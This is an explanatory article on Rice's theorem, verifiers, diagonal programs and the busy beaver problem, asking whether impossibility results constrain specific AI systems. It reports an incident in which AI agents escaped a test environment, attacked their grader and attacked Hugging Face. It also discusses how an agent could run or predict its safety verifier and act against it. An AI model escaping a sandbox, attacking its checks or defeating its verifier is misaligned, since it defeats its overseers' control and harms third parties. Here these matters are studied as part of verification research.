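# Do Rice's theorem and other general impossibility results constrain specific AI systems?

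## What does Rice's theorem say?

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Writers on AI safety disagree about what follows. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes that nothing can certify the safe behaviour of a Turing-complete AI (one able to carry out any computation) over all its inputs. RBC-Ukraine's news article *8 квадрильйонів років на перевірку* ("8 quadrillion years to check") went further, with a headline announcing that scientists had proved safe AI impossible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of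 Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers study particular programs and that a theorem about arbitrary programs does not limit that work. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites undecidability as a reason to think alignment unsolvable, but grants that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

### Programs and the functions they compute

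A program is a finite text in some programming language. When run on an input, it either *halts*, meaning that it stops after finitely many steps and returns an output, or runs forever. It therefore computes a partial function, which may have no value for some inputs. Any function that a program computes in this way is a *partial computable function*. Many programs compute the same function. For example, a program that sorts a list by swapping neighbours and one that sorts it by splitting and merging return the same results, though their texts have little in common.

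A *semantic property* depends only on what a program computes, meaning that any two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. A *syntactic property* depends on how the code is written. Examples are containing a while loop and, from Gumbau Mezquita, having a machine description with at most 100 states. A property is *non-trivial* when some programs have it and others lack it.

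For example, a program has the property "never outputs the word LAUNCH" if there is no input on which it halts and returns that word. This property is semantic because it depends only on which inputs produce which outputs. It is non-trivial because a program that always returns "good morning" has it and one that always returns LAUNCH does not.

A question with infinitely many instances, such as "is this number prime?", is *decidable* if a single algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time, and *undecidable* if no such algorithm exists.

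Henry Gordon Rice proved his theorem in his 1951 dissertation at Syracuse University and published it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953). In modern notation, programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and $\varphi_x$ is the function that program $x$ computes. Let $P$ be a set of partial computable functions that contains at least one such function and omits at least one. Then the set of program numbers $\{x : \varphi_x \in P\}$ is undecidable.

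Rice wrote about sets of numbers, each given by a program that lists its members. The LAUNCH property fits this setting because the word can be encoded as a number, and the property is then that the set does not contain that number. Rice commented that no effective general method extracts any information about the set from the program. He then added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions," which is close to the objection CSER made almost seventy years later.

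### The halting problem

Rice's theorem rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the argument in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. Suppose that an algorithm D always answers the halting question correctly. We could then use D to build a program G that takes a number $n$, runs D to find out whether program $n$ halts on input $n$, and does the opposite: G loops forever if D outputs "halts", and halts if D outputs "runs forever". G is also a program, so it has a number $g$. When G runs on $g$, it loops if D outputs "halts" for this case and halts if D outputs "runs forever". D is wrong either way, so no such D exists.

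G is a *diagonal program*, built from a given predictor so that the predictor fails on it. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that Turing's original version was about printing. He showed that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, which is very nearly the LAUNCH question. (In the paper's title, $\Pi_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ are logicians' labels for "every case passes" and "some case passes".)

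### The proof

Suppose a checker C accepts any program, always halts, and always correctly determines whether that program never outputs LAUNCH. We could then use C to find out whether any program T halts on any input I, as follows.

1. Write a new program Q. Whatever input Q receives, it ignores that input, runs T on I internally, and discards anything T returns.
2. Make the last line of Q return the word LAUNCH.
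3. If T halts on I, Q reaches its last line and returns LAUNCH. If T runs forever on I, Q never gets there and returns nothing.
4. Hence Q has the property "never outputs LAUNCH" exactly when T runs forever on I.
5. Give the text of Q to C, and read off the answer about T.

The five steps never require running Q. Writing its text is a mechanical task that always finishes, and C always halts by assumption, so the steps together decide the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so C cannot exist. The same construction appears across the literature with different last lines. CSER uses a call to an unsafe function, and a program-analysis course at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) uses a command that launches nuclear weapons.

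The same argument works for any non-trivial semantic property, not just LAUNCH. The empty function has no value for any input, and a program computes it by looping forever. Suppose the empty function has the property. (If it doesn't, we can use the negation instead, since reversing the answers of a checker for one gives a checker for the other.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program B lacks it. Let Q be a program that first runs T on I, then runs B on Q's own input and returns the result. If T halts on I, Q computes the same function as B and so lacks the property. If T runs forever on I, Q computes the empty function and so has the property. The property must be semantic because Q and B have different texts, and a property that depended on the text could hold for Q even though B lacks it.

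Rice showed in the same paper that the result holds even if the checker has to be right only about programs that halt on every input. In the LAUNCH example, let Q take a number $n$, run T on I for $n$ steps, and return LAUNCH if T has halted by then and "no" otherwise. Q always halts, yet it outputs LAUNCH for some $n$ exactly when T halts on I, so a checker that could tell whether Q ever outputs LAUNCH could also tell whether T halts on I. An unlimited supply of inputs is therefore enough to cause the difficulty, though a network that accepts only finitely many inputs is a separate matter.

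### What the theorem leaves out

Rice's theorem does not apply to syntactic properties, which an algorithm can check by reading the code, or to questions with a time limit. An algorithm can find out whether a program halts on a given input within five steps by running it for five steps. The same method decides the question for any fixed limit, even a trillion steps, but it may be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must take essentially as many steps as the limit allows on some programs.

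Many safety requirements fall outside Rice's theorem but can still be undecidable. One example is the requirement that a program never escape its sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. Two programs may return the same outputs while only one of them opens a forbidden network connection, so escape depends on the run and not on the function computed. Kang and Kim therefore work from the halting problem instead of Rice's theorem. They repeat the construction with a program that first simulates T and then runs a program that escapes. They assume that the simulation causes no violation while it runs and does not block the violation afterwards. Under those assumptions, "never escapes" is just as undecidable as "never outputs LAUNCH". A developer therefore can't make a requirement decidable just by stating it in terms of tool calls or network traffic.

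### What a verifier can still do

A *verifier* is an algorithm that takes a program and reports whether it has a given property, or reports that it does not know. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a program that lacks the property, and *complete* if it certifies every program that has it. (People who prove programs correct and people who look for bugs use these terms differently, and the DTU lecture notes have a section on the confusion.) A verifier that always answered and was both sound and complete would certify exactly the programs with the property, and so decide it. Rice's theorem rules out only this combination, which leaves three ways to relax the requirements.

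A verifier can reject some good programs. Suppose it certifies only programs that pass every returned text through a filter deleting the letter L. Checking for the filter takes finite time, and no certified program can return LAUNCH. But the verifier also rejects a harmless program that returns "good morning" without a filter. Type checkers in compilers likewise reject some good programs, and programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite the code until it passes.

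A verifier can instead accept some bad programs. It might run each program on a thousand inputs, for a million steps per input, and certify it unless LAUNCH appears. Every good program passes, and so does any bad one whose first LAUNCH comes later. Better tests catch more of these bad programs but never all of them. Kang and Kim prove that any computable testing procedure with a stopping rule will miss infinitely many bad programs, even if a trained model proposes the tests.

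The remaining option is to give no answer in some cases. A verifier can run a program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and report a violation if LAUNCH ever appears. It makes no false reports and eventually catches every program that outputs the word, but it searches forever if the program never does. A more practical tool would stop at some point and report "unknown".

Lecture notes from the University of Oregon summarize this in a rule of thumb: an analysis can be any two of automatic, terminating and exact, but not all three. For a "never" property, the rule slightly overstates what is possible. No verifier can certify every good program in finite time while never certifying a bad one. If one existed, we could run it on the program Q from the proof while also running T on I. Either T would halt or the verifier would certify Q, and either outcome would settle whether T halts.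 Pérez-Acle's main theme is that watching a program can confirm every violation of a prohibition, but no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. For a requirement such as "eventually answers every request", he shows that neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed in general.

People still analyse software despite Rice's theorem. *Static Program Analysis*, a textbook by Møller and Schwartzbach, concludes that automated reasoning about programs must generally involve approximation, and researchers have spent decades choosing which errors to tolerate.

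### Which program is the AI system?

Anyone who applies these results to an AI system must first decide what counts as the program. The weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, are data and compute nothing until code uses them. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, treat a model as a sequence of bytes that defines executable code and maps each input to an output. For a language model, the smallest such program makes one pass through the network and yields a single token (a word or a piece of one). The pass consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations, so it always halts.

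To generate longer text, the code runs the network in a loop, sampling a token and appending it to the input each time, until the model produces a marker that ends the text. The marker isn't guaranteed to appear, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent adds an outer loop in which the code passes the model's output to tools, feeds the results back, and continues until some condition holds. Melo and colleagues point out that the agent may not be guaranteed to halt even though every pass inside it is. The agent also isn't guaranteed to meet a requirement that its developers stated for a single sample.

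Whether a system has the LAUNCH property can depend on this choice. Suppose the model's vocabulary has no token for the whole word and splits it into "LA" and "UNCH". Then no single pass ever outputs LAUNCH, which is easy to prove, but the sampling loop would still print the word whenever the two tokens came up in a row. Random sampling also requires a decision about how to treat the random numbers, which people usually count as part of the input.

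The choice of program also determines which mathematical result applies. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, invokes Rice's theorem only for Turing-complete architectures. For feedforward networks, which run once from input to output without a loop, she shows that deciding a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in the worst case. Kang and Kim discuss the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their safety statement instead treats the sandbox as the program and whatever the agents do inside it as input.

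## Does a theorem about all programs say anything about one program?

Once a developer has settled which program counts as the AI system, the safety question concerns a single text. Rice's theorem concerns all programs at once. Two claims about verifiers are easy to confuse here:

- No verifier is right about every program. In other words, for every verifier there is a program on which it gives a wrong answer or no answer.
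- There is a program about which no verifier is right.

If $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is", the claims are

$$\forall V\,\exists p:\ V \text{ fails on } p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists p\,\forall V:\ V \text{ fails on } p.$$

Rice's theorem proves that every verifier fails on some program. It doesn't prove that there is a single program on which every verifier fails, and no such program exists. The two claims differ only in the order of their quantifiers, but changing that order can turn a true claim into a false one. For example, every whole number has a larger one, though no whole number is larger than all the others.

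### Any single program is decidable

Take any program p and the property "never outputs LAUNCH". Now take two algorithms that ignore their input, one of which always outputs "yes" and the other always "no". Either p has the property or it doesn't, so one of these algorithms is right about p. The same reasoning covers any finite list of programs. For ten programs there are 1,024 possible lists of answers, and an algorithm that stores the correct list is right about all ten. The word "undecidable" therefore never applies to the single question of whether one particular system is safe. (A system that accepts unboundedly many inputs can raise infinitely many questions of its own, one per input.)

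An algorithm that always answers "yes" also certifies every bad program, but a small change fixes this if p has the property. The modified algorithm compares its input with the text of p, then outputs "yes" if they match and "don't know" otherwise. It certifies p and never certifies a bad program, so every good program has some sound verifier that certifies it.

This argument doesn't help a developer, because it doesn't show which of the two constant algorithms is correct. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so nobody knows which constant algorithm is correct for this program.

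Testing doesn't settle the question either. Pérez-Acle's test ran the program for up to a million steps and found no violation. The same test needed only 1,001 steps to find a violation in a control program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million. But any counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be above $4 \times 10^{18}$, far beyond the test's range.

The useful question about one program is therefore whether a proof of its safety exists, and whether anyone can find it.

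### Proofs about one program

A *specialised proof* shows that one named program or network has a stated property, using facts about that program or network. According to Kang and Kim, a specialised proof that a program never does something prohibited usually relies on an *invariant*, a condition on the program's internal state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation.

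For example, suppose a program takes an integer $n$, sets a counter to $2n$, and then adds 2 to the counter forever, returning LAUNCH if the counter is ever odd. Testing could never cover all its inputs or steps. But the counter starts even, adding 2 keeps an even number even, and the program returns LAUNCH only if the counter is odd. These three facts prove that no input makes it return LAUNCH. Each fact concerns a single state or step, so we can check all three by reading the code.

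A computer can search for a proof that p is safe, because proofs from a fixed set of axioms are finite texts that it can list and check one by one. The search will eventually find a proof if one exists. Otherwise it runs forever, and no general rule determines when to give up. There may be no proof because p is unsafe, or because p is safe but the axioms are too weak to show it, which can happen even with the standard axioms of mathematics. A developer can't learn from Rice's theorem which of these cases applies to a particular program.

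CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Fox (2024) makes the same distinction in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, which studies when one can decide whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. He calls certainty about any given system "a tremendously high bar", because it requires a formal proof from a description of the system and of what people want from it. But he accepts that such a proof may well be possible for certain systems and requirements, such as letting people switch the system off.

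Buono (2026) disagrees in *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model*, arguing that Rice's theorem can block a proof about a single program. He accepts that we can prove how fast a sorting program runs, because the proof has consequences only for other versions of the same program. His main example of a blocked proof is one showing that a particular program solves SAT quickly. SAT is the problem of finding out whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can be translated into SAT, so the proof would also show that every such problem has a fast solver. Buono concludes that the proof would act as a decider for a property of many different programs, and that Rice's theorem forbids this.

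The conclusion doesn't follow. The proof would give us fast solvers for many other problems, because we could translate each one into SAT and run the program. An undecidability theorem would rule out only an algorithm that determines whether an arbitrary program solves SAT quickly, and the proof wouldn't give us one. Buono's own formal definition of a uniform verifier requires it to work for every machine, so a result about uniform verifiers leaves open whether a proof exists for one machine. Rice's theorem also covers only semantic properties, and running time isn't one. Nobody has found a fast program for SAT, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but not because of Rice's theorem.

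### Building a diagonal program from a verifier

Rice's theorem has a consequence for a specific program once we fix the verifier. Let V be any sound verifier for the property "never outputs LAUNCH". We can build a program p that runs V on p's own text and outputs LAUNCH only if V certifies p.

The difficulty is that p needs its own text. We can't simply paste the text into the program as a quotation, because the quotation would have to contain itself. There is a way around this, which also works in English:

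> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction itself. A program can print itself in the same way, using a template and a quoted copy of the template. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem shows that this kind of self-reference is always possible. In the notation used for Rice's theorem, for any computable function $f$ that turns program numbers into program numbers, there is a number $e$ such that $\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$, meaning that programs $e$ and $f(e)$ compute the same function. Here $f(e)$ is the program "run V on program $e$, then act on the result", so program $e$ behaves as though it had run V on itself.

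The program p works as follows.

1. Reconstruct the text of p.
2. Run V on that text.
3. If V certifies it, return LAUNCH.
4. If V gives any other answer, return an empty text.

There are four cases.

| What V does on p | What p does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies p | Returns LAUNCH | V has certified a bad program, which is impossible because V is sound |
| Reports that p lacks the property | Returns an empty text | p is harmless and uncertified, and V's report is wrong |
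| Reports that it doesn't know | Returns an empty text | p is harmless and uncertified |
| Never answers | Stays at step 2 forever | p is harmless and uncertified, because it never reaches step 3 |

V can't certify p, so one of the other three cases must hold, and p is harmless in all of them.

The argument above is a specialised proof that p is harmless. The only fact it uses about V is that V is sound, so anyone who can establish that V is sound can also establish that p is safe. So p, the program that shows V is incomplete, has a short safety proof that people can follow even though V can't certify p.

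*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a theorem about this gap when the verifier is itself an AI system. The system may decline to answer, but it must never make a false claim, and people must be entitled to assume that it never does. Such a system can't match human reasoning at verifying any non-trivial semantic property, provided that calling the system from inside a program doesn't by itself give the program that property. The system might still match or exceed people on every program except those built around it, where people have the advantage because they can reason from the assumption that the system is accurate.

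A diagonal program can also be short. Pérez-Acle proves that a sound verifier whose code is $n$ bits long fails to certify some harmless program of about $n$ bits, since the program only has to contain the verifier and a fixed amount of extra code. He built such programs for four simple sound verifiers, one of which certified a program only if its text contained no forbidden operation. The verifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the extra code added fewer than 950 characters. None of the verifiers certified the program built from it, and none of these programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

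V fails to certify the text of p, but p computes an ordinary function. If V returns an answer, p returns an empty text on every input, as does a one-line program that V could easily certify. If V never returns an answer, p computes the same function as a program that loops forever. A developer who wanted this behaviour could get it from a program that V accepts.

### Adding the missing program to the list

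We now know that p is harmless, so we can improve V. Let V′ certify p when given the text of p, and otherwise do whatever V does. V′ certifies one more program than V and is still sound, because that program is harmless. Certifying p doesn't change what p does, because p runs V, not V′.

But V′ is also a sound verifier, so the same construction gives a program p′ that runs V′ on its own code. This program is harmless, but V′ doesn't certify it. We could add p′ to the list to get V″, which has a diagonal program p″, and so on. We could also write one verifier that generates the sequence p, p′, p″, … and certifies every program in it. That verifier is a single algorithm, so it has a diagonal program too.

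Pérez-Acle proves that any sound verifier for a prohibition fails to certify infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, we could extend it to certify those too. It would then certify every safe program and no others, which is impossible.

The construction therefore gives a specific program that each verifier fails on, but it never gives one program that all verifiers fail on. For example, V′ certifies p, the program that V fails on. A developer can conclude from Rice's theorem only that the verifier in use will miss some safe programs. Whether the developer's own system is one of them depends on the system.

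Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that ordinary programs rarely cause this problem. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6% of which were unsafe, and tested whether each one performed a forbidden action within a fixed number of steps. Tests of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

The results were very different for programs built to defeat a particular checker. For each of eight checkers that always gave an answer, Pérez-Acle built programs that ran the checker on themselves and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The checker that simulated each program for the full time allowed was always right. The other seven, including one that simulated for half that time, were wrong at every time limit he tried.

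These results support CSER's remark that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. They don't show how often an AI system would be unpredictable in this way, since a short random sequence of instructions has little in common with a trained network. The Goldbach program also shows that a program can be very hard to verify without containing a verifier.

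### Could a trained network be a diagonal program?

A trained network, or an agent built around one, would be a diagonal program for V if its behaviour depended on V's verdict about it in the way that p's does. To do this, it would have to run V or predict V's verdict.

To run V on itself, the system would need a copy of V, a copy of its own weights and surrounding code, and enough time and memory. A single pass through a network performs a fixed number of operations, so it can't run an arbitrary verifier. An agent that can execute code might be able to, if it got the necessary files. Kang and Kim report that in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's agents attacked the grader, the software that scored their work, before they attacked anything else. Attacking a grader is different from running a verifier and acting on its verdict, but the incident shows that agents can reach the software that checks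 them.

Memory may be a stronger barrier. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs using $m$ bits of memory must use more than about $m$ bits. If it used much less, a program with $m$ bits could run the checker on itself and do the opposite of the checker's prediction. But a system can't run a checker that needs far more memory than the system has.

A system could instead predict V's verdict, but the argument works only if the prediction is correct. If the system does harm because it predicts that V will certify it, and V doesn't, then V's verdict is right. V's verdict is also right if it certifies a system that behaves well because it predicted it would fail. The prediction also has to come from inside the system. If the system returned LAUNCH whenever a user told it that it had passed, it would lack the property whatever V had decided, and V would be right not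 to certify it.

If a network did meet all these conditions, the outcome would depend on the kind of verifier. A sound verifier would not certify the network, so the developer would lose a harmless system but would not deploy a dangerous one. A checker that always gives an answer, such as a classifier trained to recognise unsafe code, might approve the network, which would then do harm. The diagonal argument therefore matters more for developers who rely on quick tests than for those who insist on a proof.

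### Can agents learn anything from each other's source code?

The same confusion about quantifiers came up on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source code*. It opened with a post about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI blackmails people into helping to create it. Arguments about such scenarios often assume that an agent A with the source code of an agent B can find out whether B has some property, such as following a particular decision theory. The poster objected that by Rice's theorem no A can do this reliably for an arbitrary B, and concluded that one agent can't blackmail another because it can't tell how the other makes decisions. The poster added that this holds even if the agents are clones, and that an agent can't work out its own decision theory from its own code.

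One reply pointed out that Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about specific programs. A program that consists only of "return 0" provably halts, although the halting problem is undecidable. Another reply mentioned Idris and Coq, programming languages in which a program that passes the type checker is guaranteed to halt, though in Idris this applies only to code that the compiler checks for termination. Such a type checker is in effect an automatic search for a proof, and programmers use it every day. Someone who co-wrote the CSER response objected that the post's reasoning "proves too much", since it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program.

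Another reply was that Turing's proof should be dismissed because it relies on a paradox that no solver could be expected to handle. But the program in the proof is paradoxical only if a perfect solver exists. For any actual solver, it is an ordinary program that someone could write and run, as Pérez-Acle did for his checkers.

The replies are right about specific programs, which is enough to refute the claim that agents can't determine much from source code. Still, the post is correct that no method of analysis works against every possible opponent. This limit matters more between rival agents than for a developer checking a system, because B's designer may know how A analyses code and build B to defeat that analysis. An agent that benefits from being understood can instead use code that is easy to analyse or supply a proof with it.

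The post's claim about clones is also too strong. If A and B have the same source code, A can check this by comparing them character by character. A match proves that B will return the same output as A on any given input, even if A can't predict that output.

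## Can a single named program be beyond proof?

Every verifier misses some safe program, but people might still be able to determine whether each particular program they meet is safe. Researchers have tested this for sixty years on the smallest programs through the busy beaver problem, where they try to prove which programs run forever. Running forever can stand in for safety, because a program that never reaches its halting instruction is like one that never returns LAUNCH.

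### The busy beaver problem

The programs are Turing machines. Each has an endless tape of cells containing 0 or 1, a head positioned over one cell, and a fixed number of states. A table lists what the machine does for each combination of state and symbol: which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. If the machine needs an entry that the table leaves blank, it halts. A five-state machine has ten entries, so its whole program fits on one line:

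`1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_---0LA`

Here `1RB` means "write 1, move right, enter state B", and the dashes mark the blank entry.

Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962. $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps that any $n$-state machine takes before halting when it starts in its first state on a tape of zeros, excluding machines that run forever.

No algorithm computes $S(n)$ for every $n$. If one did, we could find out whether a given $n$-state machine halts by running it for $S(n)$ steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. But each value of $S$ is a single number, and people can try to prove what it is. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó called the fourth case "entirely hopeless" in 1963, and Allen Brady published a proof of that value twenty years later. In 1990, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth value.

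The candidate for the fifth value was 47,176,870, the number of steps the machine printed above takes before halting. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in 1989. To prove the candidate correct, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or runs forever.

### Settling every five-state machine

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration did this. Tristan Stérin started the project in 2022, and most contributors had no academic post. In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Readers who trust Coq need to check only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the theorem.

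There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table. Many differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never uses. The proof avoids this duplication by starting with an empty table, running the machine until it reaches a missing entry, and branching into the different ways of filling it. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

The proof then passes each machine through a series of *deciders*. A decider always finishes, and reports "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". It is therefore a sound but incomplete verifier, and the Coq proof includes a proof that each decider is sound. Blanchard and colleagues give the number of machines that each method settled:

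| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Detecting loops | 175,373,810 |
| Tracking a small window around the head | 6,005,142 |
| Three more elaborate ways of describing the tape | 6,617 |
| Running the machine until it halts, for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Converting the machine into one already settled | 24 |
| An individual proof | 13 |

The loop decider looks for machines that return to an earlier configuration, or to a copy of one shifted along the tape. The window decider is more like the methods people use to verify software. It lists everything that could appear near the head and checks that nothing on the list leads to a halt.

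One simple machine has a single state. When it reads 0, it writes 1 and moves right, and when it reads 1, it halts. Since it starts on a tape of zeros, it moves right forever and leaves a trail of ones. The decider can prove this with a three-cell window, where brackets mark the cell under the head.

1. Start the list with the window 0 [0] 0. Record that 0 may come into view on the right.
2. Apply the machine's rule. It writes 1 and moves right, so the new window is 1 [0] ?, where the question mark is the cell that has just come into view.
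3. Replace the question mark with every symbol recorded for that side. Only 0 is on record, so add 1 [0] 0 to the list. Also record the symbol that has gone out of view on the left, in case the machine comes back.
4. Apply the rule to 1 [0] 0. The result is 1 [0] 0 again, so the list is complete.
5. The head reads 0 in both windows, and the machine halts only if it reads 1. Report "doesn't halt".

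The same method works with more states and wider windows. There are only finitely many windows of a given width, so the list always stops growing. It contains every window that occurs in the real run, so the decider is sound. But it may also contain windows that never occur, because step 3 combines pieces of tape that the machine might never place side by side. If one of these extra windows leads to a halt, the decider reports "unknown".

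For 40 of the machines, contributors found a suitable description of the tape beforehand, and the Coq proof only checks that it works.

### A machine that needed its own proof

No decider could settle the last thirteen machines, which all run forever. One of them, Skelet #1, shows why long tests are not enough. It starts repeating a pattern only after more than $5.4 \times 10^{51}$ steps, and each repetition takes over 8 billion steps. It is named after Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, whose 2003 program left 43 five-state machines unsettled.

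Skelet #17 was the last to fall. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, starts from an earlier analysis by a contributor called savask, who worked out that the machine's tape encodes a list of whole numbers. The list begins as (0, 2, 4, 0), and the machine changes it by applying the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the last number is −1, delete it.
2. If all the numbers are even and the first two are both 0, halt.
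3. If all the numbers are even but the first two are not both 0, add 1 to the first number, subtract 1 from the last, and put two zeros at the front.
4. If the first number is odd and all the others are even, add 1 to the first number and put a zero at the front.
5. Otherwise, find the rightmost odd number, add 1 to the number on its left, and subtract 1 from the last number in the list.

The first twelve changes are:

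(0, 2, 4, 0) → (0, 0, 1, 2, 4, −1) → (0, 0, 1, 2, 4) → (0, 1, 1, 2, 3) → (0, 1, 1, 3, 2) → (0, 1, 2, 3, 1) → (0, 1, 2, 4, 0) → (1, 1, 2, 4, −1) → (1, 1, 2, 4) → (2, 1, 2, 3) → (2, 1, 3, 2) → (2, 2, 3, 1) → (2, 2, 4, 0)

The last list is all even again and matches the first except that its first number is larger by 2. The next all-even list is (2, 2, 6, 0), where the third number has gone up by 2. Xu proves that, as long as the last two numbers stay below certain bounds, each round from one all-even list to the next adds 2 to exactly one number. Usually it is the number two places to the right of the one that changed in the previous round. When there is no such place, the choice depends on how many times a certain counter can be divided evenly by 2.

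Xu can therefore skip from one all-even list to the next without following every change. He uses this to prove that the machine gets from (0, 2, 4, 0) to (0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 0), then to (0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 0), and so on, with two more powers of 2 each time. Each list would meet the halting condition if not for the 2 in second place. But the machine always reaches the next list, so it never halts.

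This is a specialised proof that relies on an invariant, like the proof about the even counter in the previous section, but this invariant was very hard to find. The formal proof for this one machine, which mxdys wrote, takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

The 2021 paper on containing AI that CSER was responding to cited about 40 unsettled five-state machines to illustrate how hard the halting question is, even for tiny programs. The Coq proof has now settled all of them. People who had tried to settle these machines by 2021 found them hard, but their failure was not evidence that no proof existed.

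### The open six-state machines

The collaboration has moved on to six states, which gives about 33 billion machines. According to the *BB(6)* page on the project's wiki, BusyBeaverWiki, 1,303 remained unsettled on 30 October 2026, or 608 if we count equivalent machines once. Contributors have run each of these for at least $10^{13}$ steps.

Some of the remaining machines are what contributors call *Cryptids*, meaning that whether they halt seems to be a hard mathematical problem. The best known is Antihydra, which mxdys found in June 2024. It repeatedly multiplies a number by 3/2 and rounds down, starting from 8:

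8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, …

It also keeps a counter, which starts at 0. Each even number in the sequence adds 2 to the counter and each odd number subtracts 1. The machine halts if an odd number appears when the counter is 0. It therefore runs forever if and only if the count of odd numbers so far never exceeds twice the count of even numbers.

There is a strong informal argument that this is so. Suppose each number were odd or even with equal probability, like the toss of a coin. Let $r$ be the probability that the counter ever drops below its current value (ignoring the rule that it halts at 0). An odd number makes it drop at once. An even number raises it by 2, so it must then fall three levels, which has probability $r^3$. Hence

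$$r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 r^3,$$

and the relevant solution is $r = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$. To halt from a counter value of $a$, the machine has to fall $a + 1$ levels, with probability $r^{a+1}$. The counter rises by about half a unit per step on average. BusyBeaverWiki reports a simulation of $2^{38}$ steps that took it above $2^{37}$, or about 137 billion. Blanchard and colleagues used a smaller value, about a billion, and still put the chance of halting at around $10^{-224{,}394{,}395}$.

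But each number determines the next, unlike in a series of coin tosses, and a hidden regularity could produce a long run of odd numbers. No one knows how to rule this out. In *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, Brubaker compares the problem to the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a similar process: halve a number if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. Mathematicians believe that this always leads to 1, but have failed for decades to prove it.

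Blanchard and colleagues call claims like the one about Antihydra "probvious", a blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". They warn that a bad probabilistic model can assign a 100% chance of halting to a machine that provably runs forever. They also predict that nobody will ever prove the value of $S(6)$, joking that they are following Radó and Brady in making such predictions.

### A machine that ZFC can't settle

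Someone may still find a proof that Antihydra runs forever. For some other machines, no such proof exists, at least from ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory. Almost all of ordinary mathematics follows from ZFC. A set of axioms is *consistent* if no contradiction, such as 0 = 1, follows from it.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any set of axioms T that a computer can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Proofs are finite texts, so we can encode them as numbers and write the claim that T is consistent as a statement of arithmetic, Con(T). The theorem is that if T is consistent, there is no proof of Con(T) from T.

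We can turn this into a program, which I'll call Z below:

1. Set $k$ to 1.
2. Write out the $k$-th finite text in the language of set theory.
3. Check whether that text is a correct proof of 0 = 1 from ZFC.
4. If it is, halt. Otherwise add 1 to $k$ and go back to step 2.

Each check takes finite time, and Z halts exactly when ZFC is inconsistent. A proof from ZFC that Z runs forever would therefore prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, such a proof exists only if ZFC is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, Z runs forever and we can't prove this from ZFC.

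A statement is *independent of ZFC* if we can neither prove nor refute it from ZFC. To show that "Z runs forever" is independent, we must also rule out a proof from ZFC that Z halts. For this, we must assume that ZFC never proves that a machine halts when it runs forever. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this, because consistent axioms can have false consequences.

Z is a real program, and people have competed to write it as a Turing machine with as few states as possible. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* keeps the record:

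| States | Date | Found by | Linked formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | No |
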